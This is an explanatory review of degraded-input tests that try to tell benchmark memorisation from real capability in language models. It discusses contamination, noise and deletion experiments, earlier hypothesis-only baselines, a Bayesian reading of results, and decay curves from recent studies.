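# Degraded-input tests for telling memorisation from capability in language models

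## What degraded-input tests are and what they are meant to separate

A degraded-input test takes a question from a published test set for language models, damages or removes part of it, and checks whether a model still gives the right answer. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) did this with problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They added random typing errors to one exercise until little was readable except a few short words, the letters m and n, a required running time and some numerical limits. Several models still recognised it as the well-known exercise of finding the median of two sorted arrays, and solved it.

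A language model may answer a test question correctly because the question was in its training data. Degraded-input tests check for this by damaging the question and measuring how much accuracy falls. A model that recalls a stored answer should lose little accuracy, while a model that works from the text of the question should fail. Whether this reasoning holds depends a good deal on how one defines memorisation, capability and damage.

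### Benchmarks and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to score and compare models. GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where public benchmarks are also available. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data.

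Benchmark items can enter training data without anyone intending it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks spread quickly into code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, and how developers then struggle to keep them out of the next round of training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions as routes. It also covers developers who include benchmark items on purpose to raise a score.

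Developers filter their data, usually by deleting text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but paraphrases pass through such a filter. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found exact copies of about half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grids, and at least one text with equivalent content for 78% of the programming problems in another benchmark, CodeForces. Outsiders cannot run the same search on most commercial models, which is much of the appeal of a test that needs only the model's answers.

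A test score alone does not show whether a model memorised the answers or worked them out. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. Proof that a question appeared in the training data does not show memorisation either, because the model may not have retained anything useful about it.

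### Three forms of memorisation, and capability

In one GSM8k problem, James writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. The solution is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A model could have memorised at least three different things about this problem.

The model could have stored the problem's exact wording, so that it can reproduce the second half as it appears in GSM8k when given only the first. This allows question recall, which means recognising a known question from a fragment and restoring the rest. The model may then still have to do the multiplication.

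The model could instead have stored a link from the question to the number 624. Answer recall means producing a stored answer without working anything out. The link need not depend on perfect wording; the words "James", "letters", "friends" and "pages" might be enough to trigger it. The LeetCode case does not by itself show whether the model recalled its answer, since a model that recognised the exercise could have written new code or reproduced code it had seen.

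The last form concerns the solution method. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, found models applying a learned technique without checking that it fits the problem. One original problem is to find the probability that three people, picked at random from ten around a table, are sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then be in the middle, which is true in a third of the consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. Training is also meant to teach methods, so using a learned method is a fault only where it does not apply.

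Capability here means success on comparable problems that the model has not seen. A model can have it and still have memorised some test problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new word problems from human writers, matched them to GSM8k in difficulty and kept them private. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems, which suggests that some had partly memorised the old ones. But models that lost accuracy could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new set.

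So the same model may have 624 stored and also be able to work it out, and a correct answer to the intact question could have come from either route. A degraded-input test might therefore show which route was available for a particular answer, but it is unsuited to sorting models into those that memorise and those that reason.

This definition depends heavily on what counts as "comparable". Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on copies of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 88% on that half, and to about 87% on the half they had left out. The gain on the left-out mysteries cannot be recall of their answers, but accuracy stayed near 28% on True Detective, a different set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. It counts as capability under the definition above, though only at puzzles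 very similar to MuSR's.

### Degrading a question and rewriting it

Degrading an input means removing or damaging information needed to answer the question, while leaving the recorded correct answer unchanged. If the word "3-page" is deleted from the problem about James, the letters could have any length, but the recorded answer is still 624. Cutting the text off after the first few words is also degradation, as is adding enough typing errors to hide the numbers. Misspelling "friends" is not, because any reader can correct it and no information is lost.

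Rewriting leaves a complete, solvable problem. It can put the same problem in new words, for example by saying that James sends three pages to each of two friends every Monday and every Thursday, and the answer is still 624. It can also produce a new problem with a new answer. With 4-page letters and three friends, the total becomes 1,248. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) gives conditions for this second kind of rewriting in logic puzzles. The change should be small and local, and the new puzzle should be solvable by the same principle, be roughly as difficult, and have a single solution that differs from the old one.

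Huang and colleagues call changes that preserve the solution method simple perturbations, and edits of similar size that make that method fail hard perturbations. Suppose each letter is three pages long in the first week and one page longer every week after that. Multiplying four numbers no longer works, because the page count changes each week and has to be added up over all 52 weeks. The correct total is 5,928, but a model that applies the familiar multiplication will answer 624.

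Degradation and rewriting make opposite results suspicious, although much of the literature groups them together as "perturbation". A degraded question no longer contains the information needed to reach the answer, so a correct answer is suspicious. When a question is rewritten so that it is still complete but has a different answer, a capable model should give the new answer, and the suspicious result is a wrong one.

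### What to compare the answers with

A model may also answer a damaged question correctly by luck. Chance accuracy, the accuracy that guessing would produce, is one in four for a multiple-choice question with four equally likely options and one in three for a task with three labels. It is close to zero for a problem like James's letters, where the answer could be any whole number. A score of 35% on damaged questions is therefore close to chance on a three-label task but far above it on GSM8k. If one label is more common than the others, always choosing it beats random guessing, so the share of the most common label is a fairer baseline.

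The usual control is a set of unseen items, meaning questions written after a model's training data were collected. Sendyka and colleagues took 20 LeetCode problems published in March 2025, after all five models in their experiment were released, and damaged them in the same way as 20 old ones. No model could have memorised the wording or answers of the new problems.

A model may have information about the answer to a question it has never seen. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five sources of such information: the test item itself, the document on which the item was based, the later event that settled the answer, the general pattern to which the item belongs, and material that the model finds during the test. Keeping a test set private blocks only the first. The pattern matters most for arithmetic and programming, where a new problem may follow a template that appears thousands of times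 in the training data. Unseen items therefore don't rule out memorisation of the method.

How to read a result also depends on whether the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as many current models do. On the intact letter problem, those steps would be the multiplications. On a damaged problem, the model could also use them to guess the missing words and restore the question before solving it. Experimenters can stop the model from writing out steps by requiring a forced direct answer, in which it must give its final answer at once. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, for instance, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) switched reasoning off wherever a model allowed it.

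### Input-removal tests before large language models

Researchers were removing part of the input from tests before contamination became a concern. Between about 2018 and 2022, they did this with much smaller systems, mostly classifiers they had trained on labelled examples from the same dataset as the test. A popular task was natural language inference, in which the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither.

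Without the premise, a model can't infer whether the hypothesis follows. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67% of the test items in SNLI, a standard dataset, against 34% for always choosing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had often added a negation to contradict a premise, and had replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", to write something that followed from it. A cue like this, which predicts the right answer without the intended reasoning, is called a shortcut, and it can remain after the input is degraded. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained hypothesis-only models on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label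 baseline on six of them.

Results for reading comprehension were more mixed. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) scrambled either the passage or the question, so that only the other remained informative. On one of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of artificial exercises, a model with no usable passage scored 91%, against 93% for a model with both the passage and the question. SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of text in the passage, did require reading: the score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 79% to 4%.

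Other researchers kept all the words but shuffled their order. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers built on BERT, a language model from Google, and on two of its relatives. It used six two-label tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks. On five of the six, the classifiers kept between 75% and 90% of their originally correct predictions when the words of one sentence were shuffled. On the sixth, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to about 51%, roughly the level of random guessing. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) reports that 98.7% of the examples in MNLI, a successor to SNLI, have at least one shuffled order that still yields the correct label. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with three labels and many orders to try, some hits will come by luck.

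The closest predecessors of today's tests deleted whole classes of words. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, removed every noun from MNLI's test sentences, and BERT's accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%, about twice chance. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, extended the method to eight GLUE tasks. Removing nouns barely reduced accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive, since words like "awful" and "compelling" are not nouns. They also tested whether the classifier might be inferring the missing nouns. Given a sentence stripped of its nouns, the underlying model guessed the first missing one exactly in 15% of cases, compared with 34% when the rest of the sentence was intact. Such guessing could explain part of the remaining accuracy, though probably not most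 of it.

All this work attributed the results to flaws in the dataset. The 2021 paper presents its deletions as a quality check on benchmarks, in which high accuracy on the damaged sentences indicates a bad dataset. The classifiers had trained on thousands of labelled examples by the same crowd workers and could learn the workers' habits from them, which was enough to explain the results without leaked test questions.

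Large language models add another possible explanation, because they train on web-scale text that may contain the test items. Spiesberger and colleagues cite a figure that training corpora have grown at least 10,000-fold since 2020. People also usually evaluate these models without any further training on the task. When such a model labels a sentence pair correctly with the nouns removed, it may have seen the original pair in training, or it may be using the crowd workers' habits, as BERT did. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the word-removal tests on large models in 2026 to find out which.

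## The argument from degraded inputs, premise by premise

To get from a correct answer on a damaged question to a verdict of memorisation takes four steps:

1. The damaged question no longer determines its answer.
2. A model with no memory of the item would therefore do no better than chance.
3. A model that has memorised the item would still answer correctly.
4. So accuracy above chance on damaged questions shows memory of the items.

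The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 alone. If models without memory score at chance, a model that scores higher must remember something. An error in premise 2 therefore produces false positives. Premise 3 matters when the score is low, because without it a model could have memorised every item and still get that score, which would be a false negative.

### Whether the answer is really gone

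Sendyka and colleagues list several damaged problems that at least one model solved, though in their view nobody could solve them by legitimate reasoning. All five models took one fragment, "Given a signed 32-bit integ", for a known exercise called Reverse Integer. Many exercises could begin that way, so premise 1 holds here. Another fragment breaks off after "Is f(x) = 3^(x² − 3)", and the recorded answer is "even". Anyone who has done school algebra may guess that the missing words ask whether the function is even, odd or neither. The visible formula is even because x appears only as x², so the fragment still determines the answer unless the cut also removed part of the formula.

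Premise 1 is false whenever the damaged input still contains enough information to solve the problem. A deleted number may appear elsewhere in the text, or the answer options may reveal what a deleted sentence contained. To check for this, Sendyka and colleagues showed damaged problems to four researchers with strong coding and maths skills. None of them thought they could understand a LeetCode problem once the damage rate passed 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this measures what people believe they can read, and a model that has processed far more text may pick up information that people miss.

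Experimenters may also remove something the model never needed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and left the yes/no questions intact. The models kept most of their above-chance performance, probably because they had already learned the medical facts.

### What a model without memory would score

A damaged question can narrow down its answer without determining it. Suppose we delete "3" and "two" from the problem about James, so that he writes letters of unknown length to an unknown number of friends, twice a week. The yearly page total must still be 104 times the number of pages per letter times the number of friends. If a solver assumes that each missing number is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, two of the nine combinations give the recorded answer of 624. A model that had never seen the problem could then be right 22%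 of the time, on a question where chance accuracy would normally be treated as close to zero.

Premise 2 has also failed in practice. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was significantly higher than that of always choosing the most common answer. They then tested for memorisation with prompts that kept the question but removed the options, blanked them or made all four identical, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy on these prompts exceeded the baseline only once, and barely, so something other than memory of the letters must have raised the options-only scores. However, this check could miss a model that had memorised the wording of the correct option but not its letter, because such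 a model could do well with the options alone and still fail when all four were the same.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives a precise definition of "a model with no memory of the item". Many models are trained on random samples of the same data, only some of which include the item. The item's counterfactual memorisation is the average performance on it of the models that trained on it, minus the average performance of those that did not. Under premise 2, the second average is at chance when performance is measured on the damaged question.

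Measuring this takes a lot of computation. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) trained a separate baseline model for each of just 50 passages in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, using a very small model of 124 million parameters. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the measurement is impossible for large commercial models, because outsiders know neither the training data nor the exact procedure and could not afford to repeat the training.

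Unseen items are the usual substitute, but Zhang and colleagues show how they can mislead. Suppose a model trained without a certain item has, by accident, an even chance of behaving as if it knew that item, but never behaves that way on other unseen items. Testing the other items would suggest a false-alarm rate of zero, when the true rate for this item is one in two. Newer items may also differ from older ones in topic or style. And once a problem is public, other people write about it, so a model trained without the problem may still have been trained on material that the problem inspired. Accidents on single items tend to average out when the test covers a whole benchmark, but a difference in style or difficulty between old and new questions does not.

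### Whether memory survives the damage

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection and sorted the methods by their assumptions. Six of the eight assumptions can fail, including the assumption that a model can reproduce a text it has seen. Earlier studies had found that word-for-word memorisation takes repeated exposure and is more likely with larger models and longer prompts.

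Fu and colleagues also tested three assumptions themselves. On data from pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, the methods distinguished seen texts from unseen ones about as well as random guessing would. On one dataset from fine-tuning, the later and narrower phase, the best method was almost perfect. The assumption closest to premise 3 is that a model does much better on items it has seen than on altered versions. They did not test this assumption because it depends on conditions that are hard to arrange.

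These findings do not refute premise 3, which is about memory rather than exposure. Whether the premise is true depends on what "memorised" means. If it means that the model can produce the answer from a damaged prompt, premise 3 is true by definition, but then a model could train on a whole benchmark and still count as having memorised none of it. If it means that the model has stored the answer in some form, premise 3 is an empirical claim, and it is false whenever the damage removes the words that would have triggered recall.

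Some other tests of memorisation assume that memory is fragile. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) assumes that a memorising model should keep its old answer when a small edit changes the question's meaning, but may fail when the question is paraphrased. Heavy typing errors can change the text of a question at least as much as a paraphrase does. If memory often fails after paraphrasing, there is little reason to expect premise 3 to hold under heavy noise.

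### Six routes to a correct answer

The ways in which these premises can fail correspond to different routes by which a model might get a damaged question right.

| Route | How the model reaches the answer | Requires having seen the item? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | A fragment triggers the stored answer | Yes |
| Question recall | A fragment triggers the stored question, which the model restores and then solves | Yes |
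| Text recovery | Spelling, grammar and context reveal the missing text, and the model solves the result | No |
| Shortcut | A cue in what remains predicts the answer | No |
| Background knowledge | The model already knows the fact and does not need the missing part | No |
| Luck | A guess is right | No |

Text recovery and background knowledge make premise 1 false, because the model could still work out the answer. Shortcuts make premise 2 false. Luck contradicts neither premise, since chance accuracy already allows for it, but it can distort the results of a small test. For example, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, solved one of the 30 problems in a maths competition, and did so by faulty reasoning.

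One model may use several methods to answer questions on the same benchmark. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 newer models only the answer options and studied the reasoning that some of them wrote. In one case, the model ruled out false options, reasoning that spiders eat insects, not grass. In another, it chose 1.5 because that looked like the "messiest" number. Only the first method draws on knowledge that the full question also tests.

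Sometimes the models guessed the missing question and answered that. On ARC, a set of school science questions, when a model made a guess, it matched the original question in meaning for 83% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones. No guess matched the original word for word. This looks more like working out the question from the remaining text than recalling it, although Balepur and colleagues could not rule out leaked questions.

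### Why question recall is the hardest case

In question recall, a model remembers the question but may still work out the answer. Wu and colleagues give an example from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition maths. They showed Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the first 40% of a problem: "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The missing text asks whether 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and the model reproduced it exactly. It then worked through the solution and reached the correct answer, 7, which is the number of divisors of 24 greater than 1. Llama 3.1 8B continued the same fragment with a different question and got a different answer.

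The number 2^24 almost certainly came from memory, but the model may have got the 7 either by counting the divisors or by reproducing a solution it had read. Wu and colleagues found coherent reasoning and even Python code in such answers, and suspected that the training data contained the problems together with detailed solutions. But the Qwen2.5 models also had some real ability to draw on, since they could solve randomly generated arithmetic problems that were not in any training data, though less often as the number of steps grew.

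This makes a score on damaged questions hard to interpret. If a model restores 60% of the questions and correctly solves 80% of those, it will get about 48% of the damaged questions right this way. A weaker solver that also restores 60% but solves only 30% of those will get 18%. Someone looking only at the scores would conclude that the stronger solver had memorised much more of the benchmark, even though both have memorised the same number of questions.

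Experimenters can measure restoration separately, as Wu and colleagues did, but exact restoration is not quite proof of exposure either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected passages that the models could complete word for word. They then deleted those passages from the data and retrained. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages, but only about 1% when the deletion also covered partial matches. Some passages had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others followed predictable patterns such as counting. This is less worrying for benchmarks, because a near-duplicate of a test question is contamination anyway and few competition problems are predictable word for word.

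If a model must answer directly, without writing out its working, success points more towards answer recall. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, apply this condition to complete questions and compare the results with those for rewritten questions of the same difficulty, because a model may be able to do some of the calculation without writing it down.

### How much a correct answer should change our minds

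Since several routes lead to the same answer, a correct answer can only make memorisation more or less probable. Let m be the probability, before the test, that the model has memorised a given item. Let s be its success rate on the damaged question if it has, and u its success rate if it has not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of memorisation after a correct answer is

m × s / (m × s + (1 − m) × u).

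The likelihood ratio, s/u, measures the strength of the evidence. The inputs in the table are illustrative, not measured. The table keeps m at 0.2 and s at 0.95 and gives u four different values.

| Damaged question | u | Likelihood ratio | Probability of memorisation after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, pure guessing | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.49 |
| Four options, shortcuts available | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
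| Open numeric answer, rarely guessed | 0.01 | 95 | 0.96 |
| James's letters without "3" and "two" | 0.22 | 4.3 | 0.52 |

In the first row, 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, so the probability of memorisation is 0.19 / 0.39, or about 0.49. Even when both premises hold perfectly, one correct answer to a four-option question leaves memorisation no more likely than not. With shortcuts, a correct answer is hardly evidence of memorisation. An open numeric question can be far more informative, but not when the remaining text narrows down the answer, as it does for James's letters.

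The rate u also depends on how common the answer is. Tiwari and colleagues make the same point about text. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name, rather than because it has memorised a particular sentence. They therefore test whether the completion is also likely after many unrelated openings. In the largest models of two families, OPT and Llama, between 55% and 90% of the passages that earlier methods labelled as memorised failed this test. A similar check would suit damaged maths problems. If a model answers "2" to a large share of damaged questions whatever their recorded answers, a correct "2" is weak evidence of memorisation.

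Testing the same item several times adds less evidence than independent tests would, because a shortcut that works despite one kind of damage may well work despite another. In that case, a second correct answer adds almost no evidence. If two correct answers to the four-option question were independent, the likelihood ratio would be 3.8 × 3.8, or about 14, and the probability would rise to 0.78.

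Lowering the starting probability m from 0.2 to 0.05 also reduces the figure for the open numeric question, from 0.96 to 0.83. Lan and colleagues use a neutral 0.5 when they score whole benchmarks. They start with a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large between original and rewritten questions if there were no contamination. From this they calculate the largest likelihood ratio the result could support. A p-value of 0.05 gives a ratio of at most about 2.5, which makes the contamination score 0.71. With a starting probability of 0.2, the same evidence would give 0.38.

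### What a fall in accuracy shows

If premise 3 were true, a fall in accuracy would count against memorisation. With the inputs above, a wrong answer to a damaged four-option question lowers the probability of memorisation from 0.2 to below 0.02. But if the damage often breaks the link to the stored answer, so that s is 0.4 instead of 0.95, the same wrong answer lowers the probability only to 0.17. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the model was reasoning from the text.

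There is good reason to think memory is sometimes this fragile. Lan and colleagues found that a model's success at completing and answering known questions fell by about half or more when they paraphrased the questions. Their score allows for this by never going below 0.5, so a negative result counts as a lack of evidence for contamination, not as evidence that the benchmark is clean.

Even strong evidence against memorisation would not be evidence of reasoning. A model that relies on shortcuts will also lose accuracy if the damage removes the cue it uses. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found this when they deleted function words such as "not" from a benchmark where negation often predicts the answer.

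Accuracy can also fall for reasons largely unrelated to how the model would have solved the intact question. Models process text as tokens, which are usually common words or parts of words. A typing error can split a familiar word into several unusual tokens, which may disrupt both recall and comprehension. Deleting whole words leaves the tokens of the remaining words mostly unchanged, so if accuracy fell much more with typing errors than with deletions, that would suggest that tokens are part of the cause. Models may also give one answer more often when the input is damaged. With the nouns removed, one model in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments gave the same label to 87% of the sentence pairs in MNLI, up from 52%.

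Finally, the model may decline to answer, which is sensible when a question is missing information. Experimenters score refusals in different ways. Sendyka and colleagues asked again up to three times and then marked the response wrong, while Balepur and colleagues in 2024 gave invalid responses to four-option questions a score of 0.25, as if the model had guessed. Suppose a model declines 40% of damaged four-option questions and gets half of the rest right. Its accuracy is 30% if refusals count as wrong, 40% if they count as guesses, and 50% if they are left out.

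## Adding noise and deleting text: how fast accuracy falls

A test at one level of damage gives one score, which depends heavily on the level the experimenter chose. Repeating the test at many levels gives a decay curve, which plots accuracy against the level of damage. If the reasoning behind these tests is right, the curve should fall more slowly for tasks a model has memorised.

### Old and new programming tasks

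Sendyka and colleagues measured such curves for three sets of 20 problems. The old set was the first 20 tasks in a public collection from LeetCode, which date from around 2015. The new set was the 20 most recent tasks on the site in March 2025. The third set was the first 20 problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition maths that appeared in 2021. They damaged every problem by adding typing errors, deleting random words or cutting off the end of the text, each at ten strengths up to 1.0.

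Five models from 2024 and early 2025 then attempted the problems: Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini. A program counted as correct if it passed all the test cases supplied with the task, usually two or three. A maths answer had to match the recorded one, apart from minor formatting differences.

Even mild damage reduced accuracy much more on new tasks than on old ones. At a damage strength of 0.3, the models lost 5% of their original accuracy on old tasks and 49% on new ones. At strengths above 0.7, they solved 122 of 900 old tasks (13.6%) and none of the 900 new ones. The four researchers who judged readability found LeetCode tasks unreadable above 0.5 and MATH problems unreadable above 0.4.

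Sendyka and colleagues call this behaviour eager pattern matching. A model matches a damaged task to a familiar one by a few surface features, and solves the familiar one instead. This is question recall, perhaps followed by recall of a stored solution. Sendyka and colleagues attribute the behaviour to memorisation or overfitting, and propose using how fast accuracy falls to detect contamination.

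The totals in the paper are not quite consistent. Sendyka and colleagues report 600 altered problems, which matches 60 problems at ten strengths, and 3,300 responses, which matches five models answering those 600 and the 60 originals. But that arithmetic covers only one kind of damage. Three kinds would need 1,800 altered problems and 9,300 responses. The 900 attempts imply three kinds (20 tasks × 5 models × 3 strengths × 3 kinds of damage), and the paper plots results for each kind separately, so the larger count is probably right and the smaller totals probably describe a single kind.

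### What the curves can support

The table summarises the curves, averaged over models and kinds of damage. The ± figures are Sendyka and colleagues' own confidence intervals.

| | Old LeetCode | New LeetCode | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact problems | 61% | 33% | 61% |
| Strength at which half of accuracy is lost | 0.70 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.06 | 0.19 ± 0.03 |
| Strength at which all accuracy is lost | 1.00 | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 1.00 |
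| Slope of a straight line fitted to the curve | −0.98 ± 0.05 | −1.42 ± 0.14 | −0.73 ± 0.06 |
| Average share of accuracy kept | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 0.34 ± 0.04 | 0.33 ± 0.03 |

Sendyka and colleagues recommend the half-loss strength as the most useful of these statistics, but it ranks MATH wrongly. MATH had been public for years when developers trained these models, yet its half-loss strength is lower than that of tasks no model could have seen. Anyone using this number to detect contamination would conclude that MATH was the least contaminated of the three sets.

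The other statistics give conflicting results for MATH. The slope makes it look like the most contaminated set, but the average share of accuracy kept makes it look like the new tasks. This is because accuracy drops steeply at first and then flattens out, with some answers still correct even when the degradation is at full strength.

Some correct answers to heavily damaged problems may be guesses. One MATH problem had only punctuation and mathematical symbols left, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 both gave the recorded answer, 1. A small whole number is a natural guess when so little of the problem remains. A working program is much harder to guess, so correct solutions to heavily damaged LeetCode tasks are better evidence of memorisation.

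The comparison between old and new LeetCode tasks is also fairer, because both sets have the same format and come from the same site. But the new tasks were harder even when intact. The models solved 33% of them, compared with 61% of the old ones.

This difference probably cannot explain the result at strengths above 0.7. At those strengths, the models kept about 22% of their original accuracy on the old tasks (13.6% out of 61%). If they had kept the same share on the new tasks, they would have solved about 65 of the 900, but they solved none. Harder tasks may still suffer more from the same damage, because solving them requires more of their details. A comparison limited to old and new tasks that a model solves equally reliably when intact would control for this.

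The small number of tasks is a bigger weakness. Sendyka and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals as if every result were independent, but they used the same 20 tasks for every model, kind of damage and strength. Each task accounts for 45 of the 900 attempts at strengths above 0.7, so three tasks could have supplied all 122 solutions. The curve for new tasks is based on even less data. On average, a model solved six or seven of the 20 intact new tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved only about four, so its half-loss strength on new tasks is uncertain, at 0.46 ± 0.26.

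All five models lost half their accuracy sooner on the new tasks than on the old ones, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one model. Something unusual about the tasks could still explain it, since all five models attempted the same ones.

The old tasks are also unusually famous. They include Reverse Integer and the median of two sorted arrays, which programmers have copied, solved and discussed for a decade. The training data may contain thousands of versions of such a task. Accuracy on a benchmark question that appeared there only once or twice may well fall as fast as accuracy on a new one.

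### Why longer text withstands more noise

Sendyka and colleagues suggest that accuracy on MATH fell quickly because its problems are short, about a sixth to a quarter the length of the LeetCode tasks. Longer texts generally withstand noise better because language is redundant, meaning that it uses more characters than it needs.

Claude Shannon measured how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter of a text. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry about 4.8 bits of information. Shannon estimated that printed English carries only about 1 bit per character, because readers can predict much of the text from what came before. That makes English about 80% redundant. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* that measurements with language models give similar values.

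More context makes the next character easier to predict. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that ordinary web text kept becoming more predictable, though slowly, as the preceding context grew to about 10,000 characters. LeetCode tasks also tend to repeat information. The input limits and required running time may identify a well-known exercise even if the description is unreadable.

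However, 80% is an average, and in a maths problem most of the information that matters is in a few characters. A reader can fill the gaps in "James wr_tes a 3-page lett_r" but not the single gap in "James writes a _-page letter". Short maths problems have a high proportion of characters that can't be guessed from context, which could explain the steep early fall on MATH whether or not the models had memorised it.

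Shannon's estimate also assumes that the preceding text is intact. Heavy noise damages this context too, so each gap becomes harder to fill as the number of gaps grows. A solver that depends on context might therefore do well up to a certain noise level and then fail quite suddenly.

Length helps only if the extra text contains relevant information. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted an invisible character after every character of GSM8K's arithmetic problems. They also put irrelevant background text before each problem and added noise to that too. With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B solved 43% of the noisy problems with no background text and 5% with the longest version. On clean text, the same background lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

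### Text recovery as a rival explanation

If text is so redundant, a model might restore a damaged problem from spelling, grammar and context, and then solve it without having memorised it. This seems possible for one of the problems that Sendyka and colleagues list as unsolvable by legitimate reasoning. It is an equation in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, in which typing errors have turned the square-root command "sqrt" into "Xqrh", "xqrh", "QqTt" and "s@rf", but all the numbers and brackets are intact.

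A reader who knows LaTeX can restore the equation:

√(1 + √(2 + √x)) = ∛(1 + √x)

The solution is x = 49, since √x is then 7 and both sides equal 2. DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave this answer. They may have memorised it, but the damaged text still contains enough information to work it out.

Research on scrambled words helps explain how this kind of recovery is possible. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) searched the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, for words that differ only in the order of their inner letters, such as "form" and "from". They found only 1,372 among about 1.1 million distinct words. They then hid these words in otherwise intact sentences and had the language model BERT choose between the candidates, and it chose correctly about 97% of the time. Some of these words are very common, so ambiguity arises more often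 than their small share of the vocabulary suggests, but context nearly always resolves it.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, compared three Llama models' internal representations of scrambled words with those of the original words, on a scale where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. By the final layer, the similarity came close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing the surrounding words made little difference, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the letters of the word itself. However, all the words tested had at least ten letters, and few other words fit the letters of a long word, so context may matter more for short ones.

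Scrambling keeps every letter, while typing errors replace letters and deletion removes whole words. If models recover words mainly from their letters, text recovery should work fairly well against typing errors and badly against deletion. Question recall should depend less on the kind of damage, as long as a few distinctive words remain. Sendyka and colleagues list one damaged task that had lost most of its words but still contained "height", "vertical lines" and "container". Three models recognised it as the exercise Container With Most Water. A model could hardly have restored the missing sentences from knowledge of spelling and grammar, so question recall is the better explanation in this case.

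Separate curves for each kind of damage are therefore more informative than the averages in the table. If the gap between old and new tasks were largest under deletion, that would suggest recall.

Zhuo and colleagues' experiment shows recovery more directly. Their noise adds characters without removing any, so a model only has to ignore the additions. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 94.4% to 88.5% with one invisible character after every real one, and was still 70.6% with three.

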